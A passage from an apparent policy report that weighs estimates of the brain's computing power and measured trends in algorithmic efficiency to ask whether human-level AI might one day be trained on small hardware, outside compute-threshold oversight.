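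Byrnes guesses that writing the brain's algorithm sensibly for a chip would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of perhaps 100, though he says he gives no justification for the number. His estimate of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s doesn't count this saving, so he calls it a very conservative upper bound. The RTX 4090, a top gaming card when he wrote, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He therefore gives a 75 percent chance that one gaming computer could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. But 10¹⁴ is an upper bound only if his choices about synapses and spikes are right, and Carlsmith's central figure is ten times higher.

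### A lifetime of training

These figures are for running a system, and training one takes longer. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report that tried to forecast when AI would transform the world. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she treated compute as a key bottleneck and asked how much of it training would take. She based her answers on "biological anchors", quantities from biology that might be comparable to a training run. The lifetime anchor is the computation that one brain performs while a person grows up. The evolution anchor also counts the search that produced the brain, measured as the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems over the whole of animal evolution.

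For the lifetime anchor, a convenient length is 10⁹ seconds, a little over 30 years. With Byrnes's upper bound,

10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²³ FLOP

This is about 1/5,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. One RTX 4090 at peak speed would take 38 years to perform it, and about 1,000 of them would take two weeks. The other estimates of the brain's speed give very different training times:

| Assumed speed of the brain | FLOP/s | FLOP in 10⁹ seconds | One gaming card | Ten H100s |
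|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper bound, divided by 100 | 10¹² | 10²¹ | 5 months | 1 day |
| Low end of Carlsmith's range | 10¹³ | 10²² | 4 years | 12 days |
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 38 years | 4 months |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 380 years | 3 years |
| High end of Carlsmith's range | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 38,000 years | 320 years |

Byrnes's own forecasts were a couple of weeks on ten H100s, or many months on a single gaming card. Ten H100s can perform about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in two weeks, so the first forecast requires a further reduction of about eight times from 10²³ FLOP. Ten months on a single gaming card would require a reduction of nearly fifty times, and two weeks on one, which he doesn't claim is possible, would require a reduction of a thousand times.

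An eightfold saving is a modest assumption in a calculation this rough, since the low end of Carlsmith's range would provide it. The single card is harder to defend because it depends on most of the factor of 100 that Byrnes did not justify. With the whole factor, the card would finish in five months.

In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Byrnes assumes that training will go at least 100 times faster than human childhood because chips are faster, many copies can learn in parallel, and people learn inefficiently in various ways. A hundredfold speed-up would shorten 30 years to about four months, and finishing in two weeks would take a speed-up of roughly 800 times. Running the same lifetime 100 times faster requires 100 times the FLOP/s, so the total stays at 10²³ operations. Of the three factors, only removing human inefficiencies reduces that total.

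Either way, the cost is small. The commenter who priced a lifetime's compute at $200,000 in 2025 assumed roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. Carlsmith's central figure implies a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $700,000 at the 2025 price. A tenfold error in the brain estimate therefore determines whether a hobbyist could pay for the training, but hardly affects whether a start-up could.

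### Why Cotra gave the lifetime little weight

According to CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, Cotra herself gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent, and her median for it was about 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 10,000 times the product of Carlsmith's central figure and 10⁹ seconds. Much of the difference appears to be an allowance for inefficiency, because human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. At 10²⁸ FLOP, even a lifetime of learning would need a training run twenty times larger than Grok 4's.

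The evolution anchor is far larger. Animals have had nervous systems for more than 500 million years, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ seconds. One human-sized brain running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for all that time would perform over 10³⁰ FLOP. Enormous numbers of animals were alive at once, though most had much smaller brains.

One commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay asked why anyone should expect the computing power needed to be near that of one human lifetime rather than closer to that of evolution. Another replied that evolution seems to be an extremely inefficient search. The first answered that evolution also had much more data than a single lifetime provides. They eventually roughly agreed that both anchors deserve some probability, which leaves a range too wide to guide policy.

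Today's AI systems give another reason to doubt the lifetime figure. Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the compute of one year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, suggested that for AI the same ratio might be several hundred million. An AI that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s uses about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. Multiplying by 20 gives 6 × 10²² FLOP for training, and multiplying by 300 million gives about 10³⁰. Both totals use the same estimate of the brain's speed, so even a perfect measurement of that speed would not settle how much compute training needs.

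Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the gap, beyond the fact that algorithms differ. He discusses a proposal that a human-sized brain would ideally learn for millions of years, and that people stop early because they die. He sees some truth in it but doubts that it explains most of the gap, partly because he thinks the brain stores much less than the proposal requires.

He also thinks the ratio makes little difference to governance, because even if only a few closely watched companies could train AGI, somebody would eventually leak the finished model, and others could adapt it with little compute. That is a good argument against relying on chip controls forever. But in that scenario, the first such system would still come out of a very large training run, where inspectors would at least have a chance to see it.

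### Operations that graphics cards do badly

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about brains and AI hardware, accepts the figure of 10¹⁴ spikes per second but denies that a gaming card can process them. In the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he points out that a card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies dense matrices, which are large grids of mostly nonzero numbers. Most pairs of neurons in the brain have no connection, so a card that treats the brain's connections as a dense grid spends most of its time multiplying by zero.

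Cannell estimates that the grid would have at least ten entries for every real synapse, so 10¹⁵ in all, and that the card would have to go through them 100 times a second. This comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about the speed of 1,200 gaming cards. Running at that speed for a lifetime would take 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the European threshold.

His other objection concerns memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers from its memory. The RTX 4090 fetches about 10¹² bytes per second. If each operation needs a new byte from memory, 10¹⁴ operations per second would need the bandwidth of 100 cards, however fast each card can calculate.

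Byrnes answers that the brain holds much less information than one might expect from its 100 trillion synapses. He reasons that perhaps a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge an LLM has, such as vocabulary and facts about the world. He guesses that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 LLM, would compress to about 100 gigabytes and has 100 times more of this knowledge than any person. That leaves about 1 gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex, which is somewhat under 100 billion bits, or about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. A gaming graphics card could read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

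In 2024 Byrnes raised this limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books nearly word for word. Byrnes says the change makes little difference to his conclusion. But if the true figure is near the new limit, it would not fit in the 24 gigabytes of memory on a single RTX 4090.

Cannell replies that the amount of information has little to do with the size of an efficient circuit, because compressed information takes computation to use. For example, a small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene, but a computer has to run the whole network to recover a single point. A much larger lookup table gives the answer in a few steps. On this view, Byrnes can assume a small memory or a small number of operations, but not both.

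Byrnes objects that if the brain's bulky storage saved it computation, the brain should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. He estimates that it gets less. GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP on one forward and backward pass, while the brain's language areas use about 3 × 10¹² on a thought that takes a third of a second. Cannell puts GPT-3's figure nearer 8 × 10¹¹ and considers the two roughly equal, given the uncertainties. He adds that the brain learned its language from perhaps 100 times less data. Nobody knows how much of GPT-3's computing is equivalent to "a thought", so this comparison is weak evidence for either position.

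Byrnes also conceded in 2024 that he had confused the useful information in a brain with the capacity it needs to learn, which seems a more serious mistake. A learner may have to track a huge number of half-formed hypotheses, nearly all wrong, in case one of them gathers support. After training, developers can discard these hypotheses and keep a small model. Byrnes thinks the brain updates the hypotheses rarely enough that bandwidth will still probably not be a problem. But his post is mostly about running an AGI, and the extra capacity matters most when training one from scratch. Cannell expects developers to need about 1,000 graphics cards for that training because of the memory it requires.

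An AI chip engineer reached almost the same number by a different method. He assumed 68 trillion synapses, each updating 1,000 times a second, and calculated that 17 H100s could do the arithmetic. But storing one byte per synapse takes 68 terabytes, which would require about 960 data-centre cards costing perhaps $50 million. Byrnes replied that this assumes a virtual neuron for every real one, and that a programmer who understood what a column of cortex does could write that function directly, without simulating the individual cells.

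The reply is reasonable, but it assumes a theory of the cortex that nobody has yet. Even if the critics are right, 1,000 cards are only 1% of the 100,000 that large companies use. Based on figures from Sastry and colleagues, 1,000 H100s would draw a little over a megawatt before cooling. The hardware objections therefore make it less plausible that a hobbyist could succeed with a gaming computer, but a well-funded start-up could still afford the hardware.

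### What the genome contributes

Byrnes describes one school of thought which holds that evolution has filled a newborn's brain with finely tuned machinery, so that it resembles a learning algorithm that has already trained for millions of lifetimes. If so, someone who copied only the brain's general learning rule would have a much worse learner and would need more compute to make up for the missing tuning.

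The size of the genome limits how much evolution can have built into the brain. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, which is less than a gigabyte for the entire body. It can't list the strengths of 100 trillion synapses, so an adult must have learned most of what those synapses encode. But a small part of a gigabyte could still hold much more than a simple learning rule. One commenter also suspected that cell machinery outside the genes builds some of the brain's algorithm as the brain develops.

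Byrnes accepts that evolution tuned the brain's layout and settings, but he expects that a small team could find good values with some trial and error. The compute needed depends on the number of trials. If each trial were a full lifetime of 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train Grok 4 would be enough for 5,000 of them. Most trials could be much shorter, and neuroscience can rule out many designs in advance. If the team needed millions of full trials, however, finding the algorithm would take more compute than any training run so far, even though training the finished algorithm could take little.

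### How far the existence proof goes

The human brain shows that general intelligence doesn't need a data centre. Anyone who thinks general intelligence will always require frontier amounts of compute has to explain what the brain does that chips can't do with similar resources. Cannell's points about sparse connections and memory partly explain this, but they raise the requirement to something like 1,000 cards, not a million.

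The brain is much weaker evidence that anybody will find the algorithm soon. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, three times Byrnes's upper bound for a human lifetime, so developers have been able to afford this much compute since 2020 at the latest. No such algorithm has appeared in public since then. If the brain estimates are roughly right, developers already have enough compute, and cheaper chips will speed up the discovery only by making experiments cheaper. Alternatively, the estimates may be too low.

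The brain also doesn't show that the first version will be efficient. The brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and Byrnes's 75 percent applies three years after the method has become widely known. He lists several ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. The one he ranks highest is that researchers may miss a principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and make up for it with brute force. Greenblatt expects something similar of the first system. A thousand times 10²³ is 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4.

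Byrnes still doubts that the first AGI will appear on one of the world's largest clusters. Far more people experiment on small clusters than on giant ones, and a university group or start-up that found a much better algorithm might develop it to human level on the machines it already had. This would only work if the early version didn't use too much compute. With 1,000 H100s running at peak speed, such a group could perform 10²³ FLOP in little more than a day, but 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than three years.

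## Measured trends in the compute a given capability needs

Estimates based on the brain suggest how little compute a human-level system might one day need, but not how fast developers are approaching that level. The past decline in the compute needed for a given capability is more direct evidence of that pace. Published estimates for LLMs range from a factor of about 3 per year to about 60. A thousandfold reduction would take more than six years at the slowest of these rates and about 20 months at the fastest.

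### Estimates from 3 to 60

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. They then fitted a scaling law in which a newer model performs as if it were larger and trained on more text than it actually was. The rate of algorithmic progress is how fast this effective increase in size and data grows each year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95 percent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 6.3 to 1.8 a year. Epoch AI later used updated data and gave a wider interval, a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year.

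The data stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, not the later stages that produced reasoning models. Still, other methods have given similar numbers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a halving time of nine months for image classifiers. It also cites a study which found that, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, the cost of running an LLM that reaches a fixed test score fell about threefold a year for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

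Tests for AI go out of date within a few years because new models get nearly everything right, so it is hard to compare a model from 2020 with one from 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 38 tests into a single scale. Two models that never took the same test can both have a place on it if other models link their tests. The next step was to assume that

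capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. Estimating k requires families of models that differ in size but share a training recipe. The researchers had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, a year. The first two Llama families individually give factors of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

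The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher's analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Scher chose a series of levels on an index that averages ten tests. For each level, he found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through those models to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold reduction per year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was nearly 60-fold.

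One critic objected that the result depended on a few inefficient models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. These used so much compute for what they could do that the models after them looked like huge advances. Scher removed both and got a median of 16 and an average of 44. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought a method so sensitive to one or two models was unreliable. For one capability level, however, the same critic predicted that the compute needed would fall 13-fold over the following year, not far from Scher's forecast of 20-fold.

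Scher notes that developers increasingly train their models for the kinds of tasks in the index, and that his totals don't count the extra computing that reasoning models do when they answer. His method also picks the model with the least compute at each capability level, so a model whose compute has been underestimated may set the trend line. His overall estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 20 each year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

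A review in Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Its author, who worked on both of the earlier papers, says that his guess could change for trivial reasons. One of those papers assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false, and a critic has argued that the true rate might be as much as nine times lower. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "several-fold a year."

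### Leading and catching up

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Scher measures catch-up progress, which is how soon others can match an ability with less compute once somebody has reached it. Frontier progress is how much more the developer with the largest budget can achieve with better algorithms. Catch-up can be measured directly because both the original model and the one that needed less compute exist. Measuring frontier progress directly would require running the methods of 2020 with the budgets of 2025, which nobody has done, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller runs.

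Matching a capability is usually easier than reaching it first, because the first success shows that it is possible and followers may learn how the leader did it. Followers can also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the compute. The compute total for the small model normally leaves out the compute used to train the large one, so a trend that includes distilled models partly measures how little compute copying takes. In 2025, Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their data, but developers often don't disclose whether a model is distilled.

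For a government worried about the spread of a known dangerous ability, the catch-up rate is the relevant one, whether or not the low-compute model copied a larger one. Copying matters a good deal when the concern is a low-compute paradigm, because someone has to train the large model first. According to Epoch AI's review, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but doesn't give a developer whose largest run is 10²⁵ FLOP any new abilities at that size.

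### One year on a gaming card

Suppose that the trend continues. How long would it be before someone could train a model like Grok 4 in a year on one gaming card? The compute would have to fall from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to about 2.6 × 10²¹, the most that the card can do in a year, which is a factor of about 190,000. If it falls by a factor of g each year, the wait is

years = ln(190,000) / ln(g)

The first column of waits in this table uses that formula. The second starts from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot that took less compute to train.

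| Yearly fall in compute | Years from Grok 4 (July 2025) | Years from Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 11 | 7 |
| 6 times | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| 16 times | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 60 times | 3 | 1.9 |

Grok 4 is a poor starting point for measuring how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. It scores 147.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from many tests. Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba released in the same month, scores 145.8, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. It took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. Kimi K2.5 later scored 148.2 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If these estimates are even roughly right, xAI used far more compute than Grok 4's level required at the time. A trend line from Grok 4 to Kimi K2.5 would make compute needs appear to fall about 3,000-fold a year.

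With the better starting point, the estimates range from the end of 2027 to early 2033. They assume that the card runs at its peak speed all year, which no real training run does. At a third of that speed, the wait grows by a year if compute needs fall threefold a year, but by only three months if they fall 60-fold. The estimates also assume that cards don't improve. If hardware gets 1.3 times better each year for the same money, the 11-year wait shortens to 9 years and the 3-year wait hardly changes. The estimates also leave out memory, although a single card has far too little for a model of this kind.

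The most important assumption is that compute savings will continue at the same rate down to a single card. In 2024, Ho and colleagues extended their trend back to 2014 and calculated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed by a factor of 22,000 in nine years, but they had not observed a reduction of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. They warned that some innovations help little or not at all in small runs, and that their work gave no compelling evidence that extremely small models could ever match much larger ones.

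*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. If training compute then stopped growing, capability would eventually stop growing too, however good the algorithms became. But the paper also suggests that researchers with a fixed amount of compute might get steadily better at small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. The measured rates come mostly from a period when the leading companies were scaling up and had less reason to improve their small runs.

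*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 LLMs from October 2022 to March 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, corrected so that guessing earns nothing. The compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. The second reduction is large, but it is for a very modest score, and it is still less than a twentieth of the reduction from Grok 4's compute that the gaming-card projection requires.

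Among models from major developers that reached 15 percent, Nvidia's Minitron 4B used the least training compute, about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The gaming card would take almost exactly a year to do that much computation. Minitron scored 18 percent, while the best model in the data, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored about 85 percent. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model, and the total doesn't include the compute used to train that model.

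Training on a single consumer card is an extreme target. A thousand such cards could perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, about half the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, which is itself below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes what happens as a dangerous model needs less compute. A government first has to lower its threshold, and then developers can move to small clusters that nobody monitors. If one consumer card were enough, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible, according to the paper.

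### Who benefits from the savings

In the model behind Pilz, Heim and Brown's access and performance effects, the amount of compute a dollar buys depends on hardware, and the performance a given amount of compute yields depends on algorithms. An improvement in either relationship produces both effects.

In an example from Pilz and colleagues, a large company is the first to reach an imaginary "Capability X", followed by a smaller company and then an individual. If training a model with X costs $100 million at the start, budgets stay the same, and costs fall about fourfold a year (roughly threefold from algorithms and the rest from hardware), a company with $1 million can train one after three and a half years, and an individual with $1,000 after eight and a half. By then, $100 million buys training that would have cost $10 trillion at the start, so the company that reached X first still has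 by far the best model.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency also improves threefold a year, the leading developers' effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year.

A large company's lead in capability isn't always much protection. If a weaker model is enough to design a dangerous pathogen, the company's better model makes little difference to the victims. Pilz and colleagues hope that the leaders can use their stronger models for defence, for example to detect cyberattacks. But they acknowledge that some technologies favour the attacker, and that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. They also describe performance ceilings, where more compute stops being useful. Programs that recognise handwritten digits were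 over 99 percent accurate by the early 2000s, so the leaders could barely improve and everyone else could catch up.

### How long the lead lasts

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier measurement had put the lag at three months. The AI newsletter Interconnects describes a gap of roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. It also cautions that these comparisons run every model in the same simple setup, without the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

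The lag also varies by skill. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, which are among the abilities that worry governments most.

Closed models have stayed ahead of open-weight models while both improved, as the performance effect predicts. But a four-month lag is much shorter than the access effect alone would suggest, because Pilz and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that people can use only the models they train themselves. In practice, people who could never afford to train an open-weight model can download it the day a company posts it. The companies that train these models commonly use 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP per run, thousands of times more than a gaming card can do in a year. The lag therefore shows how quickly well-funded competitors catch up and the public gets the result, not how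 soon a hobbyist could train anything similar.

Leading developers can also use efficiency gains to make smaller training runs. GPT-5 is clearly better than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about half a year earlier. On the combined scale of Ho and colleagues, the gap is about as large as a typical year's progress at the frontier. Yet GPT-5 probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, while Mertens and colleagues use a figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ for GPT-4.5. Both numbers are rough, and the GPT-4.5 figure is probably too high, since it is eight times the largest run that Epoch lists. But even a tenth of that figure would be about six times the estimate for GPT-5. Some of GPT-5's advantage comes from the extra computing it does before it answers.

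This case partly fits the account given by Pilz and colleagues. A large company reached the new level first, but it didn't need its largest training run to do so. Anybody who ranked these two models by training compute would have watched the wrong one more closely, although watching OpenAI as a company would have revealed both.

### How much of the difference compute explains

Mertens and colleagues studied whether the leading companies succeed because of secret methods or because they use more compute. Their regression splits each model's score into parts that depend on training compute, the release date and the company, plus a remainder specific to the model. The release date stands for progress that everyone shares.

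Across all 809 models, training compute explains only 32 percent of the variation in scores. Shared progress explains about 3 percent, differences between companies explain 14 to 18 percent, and differences among individual models account for nearly half. Even within one company, a model near the top for efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one near the bottom. Shared progress over the whole period was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5, or by roughly 3 to 4 a year, which is close to the 2024 estimate.

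Compute is far more important at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to it. Between Llama 2 70B, the best model in their earliest period, and GPT-4.5, the best in their latest, they find that added compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. GPT-4.5 was rather inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

That comparison depends on the doubtful figure for GPT-4.5, which implies that compute grew almost 5,000-fold between the two models. If GPT-4.5 had been no larger than Grok 4, the growth would have been about 600-fold, and by the paper's formula compute would still have contributed about three times as much as shared progress. The paper also repeats the analysis without the estimated figures for closed models, and compute remains the main driver. A more serious limitation is that the analysis leaves out reasoning models. When the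 ten available were added, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

For most of this period, reaching a new level of capability took a lot of compute, but the compute needed to reach that level again kept falling. This is good evidence that compute was a bottleneck for training the best LLMs. It is weaker evidence about the period since GPT-5, when leading developers have improved their models without necessarily making their training runs larger.

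### Trends within one paradigm

Ho and colleagues' 2024 data include one large design change, from older networks such as the LSTM to the transformer. They estimate that it reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7 (interval 3 to 46), equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Byrnes expects a factor of 1,000, for an AI that can do much more than the LLM he compares it with. No single change in the data comes close to that. But the transformer was a change within the same paradigm, so the data contain no example of the kind of change he has in mind.

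If the trend holds, the compute needed to match GPT-4 will fall a thousandfold without a new paradigm, in about six years at a threefold reduction per year or three years at a tenfold reduction. The trend doesn't show when human-level AI will need little compute, because all of these measurements start with a model that somebody has already trained and track the compute needed to match it. An ability that no model has yet provides no starting point.

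The trends show that a fixed compute threshold will eventually become outdated, even if Byrnes is wrong. Abilities that take a very large run today will later take a small one, and people who study large runs have been planning for this since at least 2023. But among LLMs, new abilities have usually appeared first in the models of companies with a lot of compute, and models that need less compute have often learned from those larger ones. In Byrnes's scenario, the low-compute version comes first, with no larger model to copy. A yearly rate of improvement, whether 3 or 60, can't show how likely that is.

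## Experiments and research records on whether new algorithms need large compute

A yearly rate of progress combines the effects of everything developers changed. It doesn't show whether an improvement saves compute in runs of any size or only in very large ones, or how much compute was used to find it. These are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. An idea found on a single machine may be worth little to anyone without a data centre. Researchers have studied the first question by training small models with and without particular innovations, and the second by adding up the compute used for the results in published papers.

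### Taking a transformer apart

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one component from a model, train it again and compare. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used ablations to look for the 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They started with a very small modern transformer, with 3.6 million adjustable numbers. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much compute each version took to reach the same loss. For each innovation,

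gain = compute needed without it / compute needed with it

The largest efficiency gain from any of these changes was a factor of 1.87. It came from normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range. Modern transformers normalise before each layer's main calculation instead of after. A better rule for adjusting the weights gave a factor of 1.67, and a better way of marking each word's position gave 1.44. Different schedules for the size of the weight adjustments changed efficiency by less than 5 percent.

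The gains from separate changes also don't multiply when the changes are combined. Multiplying the results of the separate tests gives a 3.55-fold loss from reversing four of the changes at once, but the measured loss was only 1.33-fold. With the switch from the LSTM included, the same calculation gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the team measured 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run far worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so judging engines by swapping them one at a time would overestimate how much engines have improved.

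Some innovations are hard to test in such a small model, so the team took estimates from other papers. They used a factor of about 2 for mixture of experts, which splits the network into many parts and uses only a few for each word. They used about 3 for better training data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text. Multiplying all the factors together gives about 76, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

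### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the missing factor to scale-dependent innovations, above all the switch from LSTMs to transformers. They trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a scaling law to each:

transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is loss that no model can avoid, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Ten times the compute removes about 19 percent of the avoidable loss for a transformer and 14 percent for an LSTM. That looks like a small difference. But when an LSTM's compute grows tenfold, a transformer needs only about five times more compute to keep level with it, so the transformer's advantage nearly doubles. The two formulas give these figures:

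| LSTM's training compute (FLOP) | Transformer's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 49 |
| 10²² | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |

If the two exponents were equal, the gain would be 7 in every row. The transformer stays the same throughout, and only the size of the run changes.

The other scale-dependent change is Chinchilla scaling, a corrected rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised using most of any added compute for a larger model. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, and the rule took its name from the model they trained. The correction makes little difference in small runs and matters more as runs get larger.

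Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. Their curves, extended to that scale, give a 3,360-fold total gain. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the original figure of 22,000. Better data might explain the shortfall, or the curves might be slightly wrong.

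Algorithms improved far less over the same decade for developers with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a roughly 20-fold improvement at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from hardware over ten years.

The result also shows that the yearly rate of progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2. Part of what looks like a steady flow of new algorithms is therefore the earlier switch from LSTMs to transformers, which brings larger gains as training runs grow.

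The size of the effect is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and calls extending such results by five orders of magnitude heroic. When Gundlach and colleagues vary the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that developers have spent years tuning large transformers and hardly any time tuning large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. However, the two scale-dependent changes remain the largest part of the total in all these checks, and the direction of the effect is unlikely to be wrong.

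In a newer experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of these with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better recipes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and better text by a factor of 12. Together, they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years.

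Patel and Han think work on model design mattered mainly because it made it possible to use more compute. Large runs fail in ways that small ones don't, for example when the adjustments to the weights grow uncontrollably or the chips run out of memory, and many innovations fix such failures. Experiments with small models can't detect that benefit. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which can train on a lot of poor material without much harm.

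### Doing more with fewer chips

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago tried to sort innovations into those that need scale, which they call compute-dependent, and those that don't, which they call compute-independent. They tested several innovations on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

Three supposedly compute-independent innovations together gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger one. Two compute-dependent innovations made training less efficient, with gains below 1 in both models. Sparse attention, which limits each word to drawing on some of the earlier words, had a gain of 0.52 in the smaller model and 0.96 in the larger one. For multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing stored information, the gains were 0.67 and 0.93.

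These results support the distinction only weakly. The compute-dependent innovations improved with size but never became useful, and the gain from the compute-independent ones fell by half, though they are supposed to work equally well at every size. The team had the resources to test only two model sizes and stopped each run after 50,000 steps, while the full-size model is normally trained for about 600,000.

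The case for the distinction therefore depends mostly on the team's reading of earlier papers. The team estimates a 20- to 50-fold gain for the transformer and, by the same measure, at most a twofold gain for each compute-independent innovation. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post about the study for Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson (2025) attributes perhaps 99 percent of the historical gain to compute-dependent innovations. But the transformer's 20-fold gain comes from a model that took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, which a gaming card at full speed could do in half a day. An innovation can therefore need more compute than a toy experiment provides and still need very little by today's standards.

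Both works use DeepSeek-V3 as their main example. DeepSeek trained it while US export controls limited the company's access to advanced chips. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, about one-eleventh of the 30.84 million that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took on the more powerful H100. DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as the Llama model or better.

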